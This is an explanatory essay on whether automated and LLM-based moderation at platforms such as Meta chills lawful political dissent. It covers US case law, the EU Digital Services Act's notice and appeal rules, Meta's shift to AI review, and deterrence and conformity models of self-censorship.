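# Chilling effects when automated moderation judges political dissent

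## What a chilling effect is and how software judges a political post

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful, permitted speech because they fear a penalty or do not know where the line is. The phrase comes from American constitutional law, where the penalty was typically prosecution or the loss of a public job. On social media it describes something milder and probably much more common, in which someone with a complaint about a government or a company tones it down or drops it because of what the platform might do. Platforms such as Facebook and Instagram rely heavily on automated moderation, meaning that software decides, or largely decides, whether a post stays up and how many people see it. Since 2025, large language models (LLMs), which are general text models that can check a post against a written policy, have done a growing share of that work. Whether people say less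 when they expect software to judge them, especially about the powerful, is a factual question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts as a chilling effect.

The definition covers only self-censorship, in which a person withholds, softens or disguises something they wanted to say that would have broken no rule. People often use the term more broadly. Some apply it to the deletion of a post, but the author has already spoken by then, and any chilling effect lies in what the author and others who heard about the deletion later decide not to write. The definition also excludes a person who drops an accusation because a reply showed it to be false, since they have changed their mind. Nor does it include someone who refrains from threatening a minister for fear of losing their account, because the rule against threats is meant to prevent that.

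"Permitted" here means allowed by the platform's rules, which ban plenty of speech that the law allows. Obeying such a ban is not a chilling effect under this definition, though a user who thinks the ban is too strict may call it one and has a reason to object to the ban. Vague rules blur this distinction, because the author of a borderline post often cannot tell whether the rules allow it, and quite often a researcher cannot either. Chilling is therefore hardest to identify in the cases where one would expect the most of it.

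### From loyalty oaths to terms of service

Justices of the US Supreme Court were writing about "chill" by the early 1950s. In *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952), a case about loyalty oaths for public employees in Oklahoma, Justice Felix Frankfurter worried about the effect on teachers who had done nothing disloyal. The phrase "chilling effect" took hold after *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), in which Louisiana officials had threatened civil rights organisers with prosecution under anti-subversion laws. The Court reasoned that a prosecution can frighten people away from protected speech whether or not it succeeds. In later cases, judges used the idea to strike down vague or overbroad laws for the sake of people who were not in court because they had kept quiet. The Court limited the idea in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), when it turned away people who objected to Army surveillance of political activity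 because feeling inhibited is not enough without a specific harm or the threat of one.

Lawyers dispute whether the idea of a chilling effect applies to private platforms. The First Amendment binds governments, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choice and ordering of posts can itself be protected expression. Facebook cannot jail or fine anyone, and its users can go elsewhere. People who extend the term to platforms reply that fear works in much the same way whoever causes it, that losing an account built up over ten years can hurt a journalist more than a small fine would, and that officials sometimes pressure platforms in private. This dispute is mostly about the obligations of those involved, so it matters for choosing a remedy but has little bearing on whether fear of moderation keeps a private company's users from speaking.

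### One post on its way through the system

Suppose a nurse writes on Facebook, "Drag the health minister out of office before she closes another ward." The sentence is a lawful figure of speech and, on any sensible reading, breaks no rule. But it aims a verb of physical force at a public official, the kind of wording an incitement filter picks up.

The post first goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. The classifier learns from posts that people have already labelled, and it returns a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.83 for the rule against incitement. Other classifiers may score the same post against other rules. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes AI tools that remove a large amount of violating content, often before anyone sees it, and human reviewers who handle what the tools miss or cannot settle. If the score is low enough,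 the nurse's post appears without her seeing any of this process.

A score has no effect until the company sets a threshold for acting on it. At a threshold of 0.8 the nurse's post comes down, and at 0.95 it stays up. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" and would wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Such a change can spare many posts like the nurse's while the published rules stay the same, and a later change could catch them again in the same way. Platforms have a decent reason to keep the threshold secret, since spammers would write posts that score just below it. Still, the rules a platform enforces can come to differ from the rules it publishes,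 and a post's author can read only the published ones.

If the post stays up and a supporter of the minister reports it, the report may not reach a person. Meta explains in its account of how it ranks content for review that people and technology both handle user reports, and that when the technology can analyse a post, it takes action or leaves the post alone without human involvement.

Uncertain cases go to review. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes how human teams make the final call on posts that a new tool scores with low confidence, and how the tool learns from thousands of those calls. Increasingly, though, the reviewer is an LLM. A classifier can only score a post for the rule it has learned from examples, whereas an LLM can take the policy along with the post and return a ruling, with reasons if the company asks for them. In principle this should help the nurse,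 because the meaning of "drag" depends on the rest of her sentence, and older tools sometimes struggled with satire and with shifts in everyday language, as heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) notes. But the same article reports that Meta's LLMs learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If those reviewers tended to misread angry metaphors, the models may well have learned to misread them too. The nurse cannot tell whether a person, a classifier or an LLM has reviewed her post.

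The platform then applies a penalty. Meta sums up its approach as "remove, reduce and inform". "Reduce" means demotion, in which the platform shows the post to fewer people without taking it down. A violation may also put a strike on the account. An author who collects enough strikes loses features for a time, then faces suspension, and may finally lose the account. Demotion is the most awkward of these penalties for somebody trying to learn what the rules allow, because the post looks the same on the nurse's page while its audience shrinks. A low view count may mean that the post was demoted, but it may also mean that the post is dull or that the ranking system predicts her friends will prefer holiday photographs.

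### Notice and appeal under European law

How much the nurse learns after a penalty depends on where she lives. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms of every size to provide a statement of reasons when they restrict content they consider illegal or contrary to their terms. This applies to demotion and account suspension as well as removal. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools, and the ways to contest the decision. It does not have to include the score or the threshold. Platforms also do not have to provide a statement when a post reaches few people merely because the ranking system predicted little interest in it, so an EU author who hears nothing still cannot be sure whether the post was penalized or simply ranked low.

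Meta does not yet seem to notify every user it penalizes. In its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (the Board is the body that Meta funds to review its content decisions), the company said that notification rates had risen over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and were approaching 100% for content it restricted under local law. The earlier rates must therefore have been below 100%, so some users had been penalized without being told. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), users whose posts are removed after a formal report from a government now get a more specific notice, which is one of the more useful changes for someone who criticizes a minister.

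If the nurse disagrees, Article 20 of the DSA gives her at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and bars the platform from deciding the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though that body's decision does not bind the platform. Neither article applies to the smallest firms. How often either route succeeds is contested.

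Until now, people appealing a decision on Facebook or Instagram could not add explanations or evidence, according to the European Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025 (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). The nurse could register that she disagreed, but she could not explain that she was using a figure of speech. Meta denied at the time that it had broken the law, according to Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026), but it kept negotiating while facing a possible fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue. On 30 November 2026, the Commission announced that Meta had made binding commitments, which it has four months to carry out (press release, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). People who contest a removal or a demotion will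 get a text box and may attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026).

It is less clear who will read the text box. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) suspects that Meta automates complaint handling as well as moderation. The article quotes Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, asking Meta to state who examines the evidence and what part automation plays. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that it had closed the case without finding that Meta complied with every rule on reporting. Its inquiry into the visibility of political content on Meta's platforms, which concerns demotion, remains open.

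The DSA's transparency duties serve the public more than the nurse. All but the smallest platforms must publish regular reports on their moderation, including their use of automated tools and indicators of those tools' accuracy. They must also send their statements of reasons, with personal data removed, to a public database run by the Commission. The largest platforms report twice a year, and Meta moved its own integrity reports to the same schedule in 2026, as it had announced in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). A researcher can learn from these documents how many posts a platform restricted under a given rule, but the nurse cannot learn from them why hers was restricted.

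### When the account is the problem

Platforms also run systems that judge behaviour rather than words, and these can act on an account even if all its posts are within the rules. Meta's AI recognises impersonators partly from their posting patterns, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The accompanying announcement, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026), describes stopping an account takeover after a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which a human reviewer would have found harmless on its own.

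Posting speed is another such signal. Anti-spam systems commonly restrict accounts that post or comment much faster than most people do, and Meta's spam rules cover very frequent posting by hand as well as by script. Bot networks post this way, but so does a demonstrator who puts up forty short updates in an hour, or a campaigner who pastes the same appeal into thirty local groups. If the nurse did this during a strike at her hospital and was blocked from posting that evening, she might easily conclude that the platform objected to her views on the minister. She would be wrong about the cause, but her conclusion would still affect what she wrote the next day. Research on chilling effects that relies on users' own explanations of what happened to them can therefore misidentify the cause. The DSA does not entirely remove this problem, because its duty to give reasons has an exception for deceptive,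 high-volume commercial content, and a system that mistakes a burst of political posts for such spam may leave the author without an explanation.

Account-level decisions have also had less outside scrutiny. The Oversight Board did not take up its first review of how Meta disables accounts until the second half of 2025. Ströbele Romero describes wrongful suspensions as a large problem, and Dimitratou told her of more than 700 reports from across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries. One organisation collected these complaints, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

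### What "opaque" means

Critics often call automated moderation opaque, which can mean two things. Engineers call a model opaque when nobody can explain its inner workings. In the sense that matters for the chilling effect, a moderation system is opaque to an author to the extent that she cannot find out beforehand how it will treat a post, or afterwards whether it acted, under which rule, and whether a person was involved.

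A system can be opaque in one of these senses and not the other. A secret list of forbidden words is easy to explain but completely opaque to the people whose posts it catches, while a neural network that no one fully understands could be part of a system that promptly notifies every author which sentence broke which rule. Replacing a classifier with an LLM therefore does not by itself make moderation more or less opaque to the people whose posts it judges. An LLM can write a reason for each decision, while a classifier may give only a score, but the reason helps only if it is the true one and the company passes it on.

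The nurse can read the rules before she posts, but she cannot see the score, the threshold or the reviewer's identity. She can see that a post has been removed, but she usually learns of a demotion only through a notice. A restriction for odd behaviour may look to her like a penalty for her opinions.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Meta is the best-documented case of a platform handing review work to LLMs. In May 2025, according to the US public radio station WYSU (2025), the company wrote that it was beginning to see LLMs outperform people "for select policy areas". Meta went further on 19 March 2026, announcing that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would deploy each system only once the system had consistently outperformed existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta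 to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new systems were built on large language models, a term Meta's announcement does not use.

Meta's announcement is narrower than many summaries suggest. Its published early results concern scams, impersonation of celebrities, adult sexual solicitation, a stolen account and a fake shop. None concerns political speech, where a correct ruling depends much more on tone and context. Meta left its written rules unchanged and kept the right to appeal, but it promised a human final decision only for appeals against the disabling of an account. Whether a human decides an appeal over a single post is left to Meta's discretion, except in the EU, where users can rely on Article 20.

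Three months later the pace looked faster. On 25 June 2026 the Financial Times reported, from people familiar with the matter, that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company planned to go beyond 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Second-hand accounts have blurred both figures. The first is a share of the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all moderation or of staff. Most moderation never reached a person, since by Meta's count users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The 90% applies to what The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) calls "specific content formats". Neither that article nor heise online names the formats, so whether they include political posts is unknown. Accounts also differ on when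 half the requests were replaced. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025, whereas *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, gives 2026 and adds that human reviewers usually handle appeals.

Meta defends the change by citing internal tests in which LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Some employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and that the models still removed or hid harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism. According to heise online, the company used to moderate with Google's Gemini and has now told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A model built by Meta may therefore moderate posts that attack Meta.

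## The view that opaque moderation silences critics in advance

Many legal scholars, privacy researchers and civil-liberties groups think that opaque moderation does much of its harm to dissent before anyone posts. Even if a platform wrongly removes only one political post in a thousand, its users cannot see that rate, and those who think it is much higher will keep some of their criticism to themselves. A nurse who wants the health minister out of office may therefore post nothing, and moderation reports do not include posts that were never written.

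People who hold this view disagree about why critics stay quiet. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) explained chilling effects as a calculation about punishment, and most lawyers have followed that account since. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) explained them mainly as conformity.

### Fear of a fallible judge

Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, started from the fact that courts make mistakes. Laws are imprecise, and police, prosecutors, judges and juries apply them in ways that nobody can fully predict. Even someone who knows that her speech is lawful must therefore consider the chance that a court will find otherwise, and the expense of defending herself even if she wins. If she is cautious, she keeps her speech well within what the law allows.

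The US Supreme Court had already described this margin in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a case about criticism of officials. The newspaper had printed an advertisement supporting civil rights protesters that contained small errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama, and a jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics liable for such errors would hold back even true statements, because they might doubt they could prove them in court, and would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". Schauer turned this concern into a general theory, which he called "just a branch of decision theory", as quoted by Penney.

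Schauer called the deterrence of unlawful speech benign and objected only when fear of a mistaken verdict also deters lawful speech. Since courts will always make some mistakes, he concluded that lawmakers have to choose which kind they prefer, and that they should err toward allowing too much speech. On a platform, this reasoning supports a high threshold for removing posts, like the one Zuckerberg promised in January 2025.

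In some ways the theory fits platforms better than courts. A court states the charge, hears the defendant before punishing her, and usually gives public reasons. A platform acts before hearing from the author, keeps its threshold secret, and may tell her little about why. But its penalty is far lighter than a prison sentence or a ruinous libel judgment. Whether platforms deter as much speech as courts depends on how people weigh the greater uncertainty against the smaller penalty.

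### Fear of standing out

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar who has also studied chilling effects empirically, thinks Schauer got the psychology wrong. Research on criminal deterrence suggests that people rarely know the rules and often do not weigh the pros and cons, and one review Penney cites found the effect of sanctions "modest to negligible". Visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell after the 2013 revelations of US government surveillance, and Penney concluded from this that people also hold back when they have no legal penalty to fear.

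Penney's alternative starts with ambiguity. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light only seemed to move, so there was no correct distance. People's answers varied widely when they were alone, but in groups of three, answering aloud, they converged on a shared figure and kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone. Penney argues that people respond to an unclear law, or to the possibility that someone is watching, in much the same way, by looking at what others do and copying it.

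Sherif's experiment differs greatly from posting about a minister, because his subjects were judging a speck of light and had no political opinion to suppress. Penney cites closer evidence from experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, who found that people facing an ambiguous legal rule relied mainly on social norms, and did so more as the ambiguity grew.

On this account, people both fall silent and produce speech that they think will pass. The nurse might write that the ministry "faces difficult choices", which she does not quite believe, and a researcher counting posts about hospital closures would record no change. Penney also predicts that an ordinary statute will have a weak chilling effect, surveillance a stronger one, and a threat aimed at a particular person the strongest. Moderation can fall into the last category, since a platform may judge an individual post and put a strike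 on its author's account.

Penney's later book extends the theory to governments, companies and technology that reinforce one another. Its introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (2025), tells the story of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York. In August 2020, dozens of police officers surrounded Ingram's apartment over the alleged use of a megaphone at a protest. One officer held a facial-recognition report that included a photograph from Ingram's public Instagram account. A court later dismissed the charges, but Ingram cut back on protesting, withdrew from social events and turned down work. Ingram was reacting to the police, and no moderation system was involved. The case is relevant to moderation only because it shows that people who post about politics may have more to fear than the platform's penalties.

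### Where the two accounts predict different behaviour

Suppose a platform announced that it would keep scanning political posts but never again penalize anyone for them. On Schauer's account, the chilling effect should end once users believed the announcement, whereas on Penney's, some of it should remain because they would still feel watched.

The theories also differ on who goes quiet. If the nurse has a ten-year-old account and a complaint that most of her friends share, Schauer's reasoning predicts caution because she has much to lose, while Penney's predicts that she will speak because her friends agree with her. The predictions reverse for someone with a throwaway account and an unpopular opinion. Conformity can also make speech harsher. A newcomer to a group where everyone abuses the minister may join in, which fear of a penalty alone would not explain.

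Schauer's and Penney's accounts may also differ on notices. If a notice identifies exactly which sentence broke which rule, the nurse is less uncertain, so on Schauer's account it should help her say everything the rules allow next time. But she also learns that the platform has singled her out, which on Penney's account should make her more careful. Penney and several colleagues have studied this kind of personal enforcement in copyright notices, but we can't tell from the theory alone which effect is larger.

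The two explanations can be hard to separate in practice. Penney accepts that deterrence matters where enforcement is targeted, and a drop in political posting after a wave of suspensions would fit either explanation. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the penalty while keeping the audience the same, or the reverse.

### The arithmetic of staying quiet

The deterrence account fits in one line. Suppose a person gains a benefit b from posting, believes there is a chance p that the platform will penalize the post, and would lose c if it did. She posts if

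b > p × c

Suppose b is 1 and c is 50 for someone who would lose an account she has built up over many years. She posts only if she thinks p is below 1/50, or 2%. If the true chance is 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.05, a twentieth of what she would gain, so she would be better off posting. But she has to act on her own estimate of the chance, so she stays silent if she thinks it is above 2%.

Opacity affects this perceived p. The nurse cannot look up how often the platform wrongly penalizes posts like hers. She hears about the suspended activist but not about the thousands of activists who posted that day without trouble. If her posts get fewer views, she may suspect a demotion that never happened. Her mistake may also last, because someone who overestimates the danger does not post and so never finds out that the post would have survived, whereas someone who underestimates it posts and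 learns from the penalties.

Some speech will be lost even if most users judge the risk of moderation correctly. If nine in ten users guess the true risk of 0.1% and the tenth guesses 5%, the tenth stays silent. Accurate information would lead that person to speak again.

Opacity can also encourage speech, because users who have never heard of demotion will post without fearing it. If a platform closed accounts over 5% of harmless political posts, publishing that figure would frighten people who now post without knowing the risk. The argument that transparency cures chilling effects therefore assumes that the true error rate is low enough to reassure people.

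Strikes raise c, the loss from a removal. Suppose that losing a single post is a loss of 2 to the nurse, and that the platform closes an account at the fifth strike. With a clean record, she posts even if she puts the chance of removal at 10%, because her expected loss is only 0.2. With four strikes, she would also lose her account, so her expected loss rises to at least 5 and she keeps quiet. This slightly understates the loss from a first strike, which also brings her closer to losing the account.

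Frequent posters face a higher risk than the error rate for a single post suggests. At a wrongful-removal rate of 0.1%, a campaigner who posts 1,000 times a year has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful removal, if the errors are independent. The chance of at least five, enough to close the account in this example, is only about 0.4%. But software errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads "drag" in one post will probably misread it in the next, so a campaigner who reuses a few metaphors could collect strikes much faster.

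### When the authority can adjust its penalties

In that calculation the platform's behaviour is fixed. In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) model an authority (a government, a corporation or a social media platform) that changes its policy in response to what people say. Each person under it has a desired level of dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and a boldness, β, which measures how much she values speaking as she wishes relative to avoiding punishment. She then chooses how much dissent to express, *a*, from 0 to δ.

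The authority has three settings. Its tolerance, τ, is the level of dissent it lets pass, and its severity, ψ, is the size of the penalty. Its surveillance, ν, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much it notices. It observes a statement with dissent level a with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, so stronger dissent is easier to spot. It punishes the speaker only if it observes the statement and a is above τ. The speaker's payoff is β(1 − δ + a) minus any punishment. The authority loses α for every unit of dissent expressed, plus an amount equal to the punishment it imposes.

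Under what Daymude and colleagues call uniform punishment, every violation that the authority observes costs the speaker the same amount, ψ. People whose desired dissent is within the tolerance say what they want. Beyond it, a person speaks her mind only if she is bold enough and her desired dissent exceeds

(βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

With a boldness of 2, a tolerance of 0.2, surveillance of 0.5 and a severity of 1, this cut-off is 0.6. Someone who wants to express dissent of 0.4 cuts back to 0.2. Someone at 0.8 says everything, because she would mind holding back more than the expected punishment. If the authority doubles the severity to 2, the cut-off rises above 1, and even the person who most wants to dissent cuts back to 0.2.

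If the penalty is instead proportional, equal to ψ multiplied by the distance past the tolerance, the pattern reverses. With a severity of 2 and the other settings unchanged, everyone with views up to 0.6 speaks freely, and people with stronger views tone them down to 0.6. Part of the improvement comes from smaller penalties, since no violation in this example can now incur the full 2. But the choice of penalty also changes who holds back, because uniform punishment can silence moderate critics while radicals keep talking.

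Daymude and colleagues describe platform moderation as often proportional, because the consequences range from removing a post to banning an account. That is true for a user with a clean record, but a user one strike from a ban would lose her account for a mild violation just as she would for a serious one, so her punishment is close to uniform. A platform that wanted to spare moderate critics would therefore do better to close accounts only for serious violations than to let minor ones add up to a ban.

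In the model, an authority can end all dissent in any population by tolerating none, observing everything and threatening a penalty large enough to outweigh everyone's boldness. If people believe the threat, nobody dissents and the authority never has to carry it out. The number of removals can therefore be low whether people have very little fear or a great deal.

Few authorities could introduce such a policy overnight, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that starts with a moderate policy and changes one setting slightly at a time, keeping each change that reduces its total burden. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority at first became more lenient, because punishing almost everyone would have been too great a burden. By about round 250, it tolerated all dissent. It then lowered its tolerance while raising surveillance and severity, and people with strong views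 gradually reduced their dissent to stay within the limit. Punishment spiked around round 750, when the boldest people kept exceeding the limit, and by round 5,000 dissent had nearly vanished.

Bolder populations fared better in the model. When people's desired dissent was moderate on average and they were bold enough, the authority almost never turned to suppression and ended up tolerating nearly everything. Early defiance protected everyone by raising the cost of punishment. Automated moderation may weaken that protection, since removing a million posts with software costs a platform little. In the model, a lower cost of punishment corresponds to a higher α, the weight the authority gives to dissent relative to the cost of suppressing it.

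The model fits a censoring government better than Meta. The authority in the model dislikes dissent itself, whereas a company that sells advertising may profit from a long argument about the health minister. The authority also never punishes anyone who stays within the limits it tolerates, so it makes no false positives. People who censor themselves in the basic version are obeying a rule against dissent, so they are not chilled in the strict sense.

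In the model, chilling occurs when people misjudge the rule. The results for individuals also hold when people have only noisy estimates of the authority's settings. Suppose the authority tolerates dissent up to 0.4, but the nurse thinks the limit is 0.2. If she wants to express 0.3 but does not dare exceed the limit she imagines, she expresses 0.2 and withholds speech that the authority would have allowed. Such mistakes are easier to make when the threshold is secret. But the nurse treats her guess as correct and speaks right up to it. Schauer's cautious speaker would stay further below the guessed limit in case it was wrong, so the model may understate the chill that uncertainty causes.

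### Why dissent would suffer most

Opaque moderation could discourage any kind of post, but people who hold this view have several reasons to expect it to discourage political criticism more than other posts.

Dissent often looks like something the rules forbid. Protesters talk of fighting, toppling and bringing down, and people who document a massacre may post the same footage as those who celebrate it. A journalist who reports on an armed group has to name it. A filter that relies on vocabulary or images will judge such posts less reliably than everyday ones, and the people who write them may well know this, which raises their estimate of p. An official's supporters can add to the risk by reporting posts that criticize the official.

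A successful appeal can also come too late to be of much help to a political organiser. If a platform wrongly removes a call to a weekend demonstration on Thursday and restores it on Monday, the post has lost nearly all its value to the organiser, whereas a shop whose product photograph is wrongly removed for the same length of time loses four days of sales. Someone who expects such a delay may decide that the post is not worth writing.

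The most general reason is that people weigh only their own benefit from a post, b, against the expected penalty. A person who exposes waste at a hospital gains little personally, perhaps some satisfaction and a few grateful comments, while thousands of patients may benefit. If her b is 1 and the benefit to everyone else is 100, an expected penalty of 2 is enough to stop her. An influencer who earns money from each post has a much larger b and keeps posting. The same rules and error rate can therefore discourage the whistleblower while barely affecting the influencer.

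Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026), in *Chill*, argue that American law protects speech partly because it benefits society, and that the harm to society from chilled speech justifies a remedy reaching beyond the people who bring a case. They want courts to treat a chilling effect as sufficient grounds both for hearing a challenge and for striking down a law. Their argument concerns governments, so it does not automatically apply to a company with speech rights of its own, but on a platform, too, the speaker bears the burden of speaking while the public shares the benefit.

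Norton (2025) likewise describes, in *Fear and Free Speech*, the loss to the public when people who fear government punishment express themselves less or differently. Norton adds that people also fall silent when they fear violence from a speaker. This complicates any argument for lighter moderation, because a platform that leaves threats up may chill the speech of the people they target.

### The civil-liberties case

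The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has responded to these worries with demands. In April 2020, as many platforms rapidly adopted automated moderation at the start of the pandemic, EFF argued that it should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Six years later, EFF's York and McSherry (2026) recalled that position in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, conceding in the title that it would not be temporary. In a second post three days later, they argued that accountability must keep pace, and opened with leaked Meta documents about mistakes by the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content.

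EFF also helped write the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards that a coalition of civil-society groups and academics first published in 2018. Under the original version, platforms should publish the number of posts and accounts they act against, notify each affected user with a reason, and offer a timely appeal to someone not involved in the first decision. In the simple model, published numbers and clear notices would improve people's estimates of p, and a working appeal would lower c. The numbers would help most if they included errors as well as removals, since people who follow the rules can learn little about their own risk from a large total.

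Civil-liberties groups can make this argument without assuming that a platform wants to protect the minister. A careless filter can frighten the nurse as much as a biased one, because she cannot tell them apart. The same uncertainty helps governments hide private pressure on companies to remove criticism, since a user who loses a post this way may see only a routine notice about community standards. On this view, secrecy does harm even where nobody has abused it, because users must allow for the possibility that somebody has.

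### What has to be true

The view depends on factual claims that no model can establish. Many users must overestimate the chance of a wrongful penalty and act on that belief when they write. The penalties must also matter enough to outweigh what people gain from posting. If most users would not mind having a post removed, or do not think about moderation at all, even a very inaccurate estimate of that chance will have little effect on what they write. If Penney is right, the estimate matters less than whether people feel watched and what they believe others are saying.

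For this view to hold, the speech that people withhold must also be criticism that the rules allow, and it must be lost in some real sense. A critic who makes the same point on another platform, or in milder words that readers understand just as well, has lost much less. People who criticize governments and companies must hold back more than other users do. For automation to be the cause, they must hold back more than they would under human moderators, who also made mistakes and whose decisions were often just as opaque.

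## The views that the chill is small, outweighed or repairable

Few people deny that fear of moderation sometimes keeps someone quiet, but sceptics think the loss is small or unproven. Scholars of online abuse argue that moderation also protects the speech of people whom abuse would otherwise drive away. Others, including some of the civil-liberties groups most worried about automation, think that clear rules, stated reasons and a real appeal would repair most of the damage. These views are compatible, but they lead to different advice. A sceptic might leave platforms alone, while the others want them to moderate more, or more carefully.

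### How good is the evidence for a chill?

Leslie Kendrick made the sceptical case in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013) through a puzzle in American law. An official who sues over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth, even though the statement does the same damage whatever the speaker had in mind. The usual explanation is Brennan's from *Sullivan*, that courts protect some false statements as a buffer for true ones.

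Kendrick objects that this answer requires a court to predict what people would have said under a different law, and then what they will say once it adopts a particular remedy. She thinks both predictions face "intractable empirical difficulties", and that the chilling effect is therefore too weak a reason on its own for choosing one standard of intent over another.

The same problem arises with a platform's threshold. To know whether raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 would free political speech, one would need to know how many people now withhold permitted posts because of the lower threshold, and how many of them would notice the change. A nurse who has never heard of thresholds may keep writing as before.

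Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised a similar objection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to send the state the names of their large donors, on a form they already filed with the federal government. Six justices struck down the requirement because it might deter donors. Sotomayor, writing for the other three, complained that the majority had not made the challengers show that it burdened anyone. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, who want courts to protect chilled speech more strongly, concede that neither side offered a test for how much proof is enough.

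Suneal Bedi, who teaches business law and ethics at Indiana University, used text analysis in *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* to examine how social media speech restrictions affect what people write. He concluded that the restrictions have little or no effect on a message's content and at most slightly alter its style or tone. He discussed the study on ThinkND's *Not the (Speech) Chilling Effect We Think*.

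Sceptics also distrust surveys in which people describe their own fear. Calvert's *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (2025) reported a poll of 813 people in the United States, in which 65% said they were afraid to speak freely, but a person can be afraid and post anyway. The most common reasons were fear of violence (42%), of tension with family and friends (37%) and of being seen in a certain way (33%), none of which is about moderation. Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) did ask about legal notices and surveillance, but it used hypothetical scenarios, and people may be poor judges of what they would do.

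Few people mention moderation when researchers let them explain in their own words why their posts differ from their private opinions. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 390 American social media users about this gap. In the open-ended answers, 100 people mentioned how they would look to others, most often because they wanted acceptance or hoped to avoid conflict. Only four mentioned the platform itself, a category that also covers matters such as anonymity. Those four are less than 3% of respondents even after excluding the 235 who reported no gap, did not post or gave no reason. People were also more likely to stay silent if they thought few of their contacts agreed with them.

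Finally, people adapt. A writer who distrusts Facebook can use another service, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that decentralised services such as Mastodon let users change servers without losing their contacts, much as someone can leave Gmail and still email the same friends. Some people respond to a threat by speaking up. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel study of 504 people in Hong Kong that found no direct effect of the 2020 national security law on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but their fear led them to guard their privacy more carefully and engage more in politics. A sceptic may reasonably ask why losing a post should silence anyone if a law with long prison sentences can have this effect.

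### The reply to the sceptics

Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. People who agree to answer questions about politics under a national security law are probably bolder than those who refuse. Wang and colleagues' respondents were explaining in general why their posts differed from their beliefs, and those who worried about an unfriendly audience may partly have feared that it would report their posts. One of the twenty interviewees, a woman over 55, did bring up moderation. She had noticed that people on YouTube "can't say certain words, or they get punished for it".

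Demanding proof can also reward secrecy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law that they said made them avoid confidential conversations. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they could not show that the government was likely to intercept their calls. As Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky point out, no one could have shown this, since the National Security Agency does not tell people when it listens. A few months later, leaked documents revealed very large-scale surveillance under that law. A user who suspects a secret demotion faces much the same problem, because the company holds the records that would prove or disprove it.

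Kendrick accepts that some rules chill speech and thinks a lack of measurement is not a sound reason to dismiss the worry. The measurement problem she raises may be less severe on a platform than in a court. A legislature cannot easily apply a law to a random half of the population, but a company can change the threshold or the wording of a notice for a random half of its users and count what both halves write. Companies are therefore best able to settle the question, but evidence of a chill would embarrass them.

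A small average effect can still be serious. If people withheld one political post in 200, normal swings in the news would make the loss very hard to see in daily post counts. But the missing post might have come from the only accountant in a ministry who knew where the money went. I expect the sceptics are right about most users most of the time, but that doesn't tell us what happens to the few whose silence harms the public most.

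### Speech that moderation makes possible

Penney's theory predicts that surveillance and personal threats make people conform, and he thinks abuse from other users does too. In *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, Citron and Penney (2024) argue that removing content does not always harm free expression. People who are stalked, threatened or exposed online tend to close their accounts and withdraw, so a platform that removes the abuse may end up with more speech. On this view, critics of moderation should compare a moderated platform with the same platform under lighter moderation, where abusers silence some users, rather than with one where everybody speaks freely.

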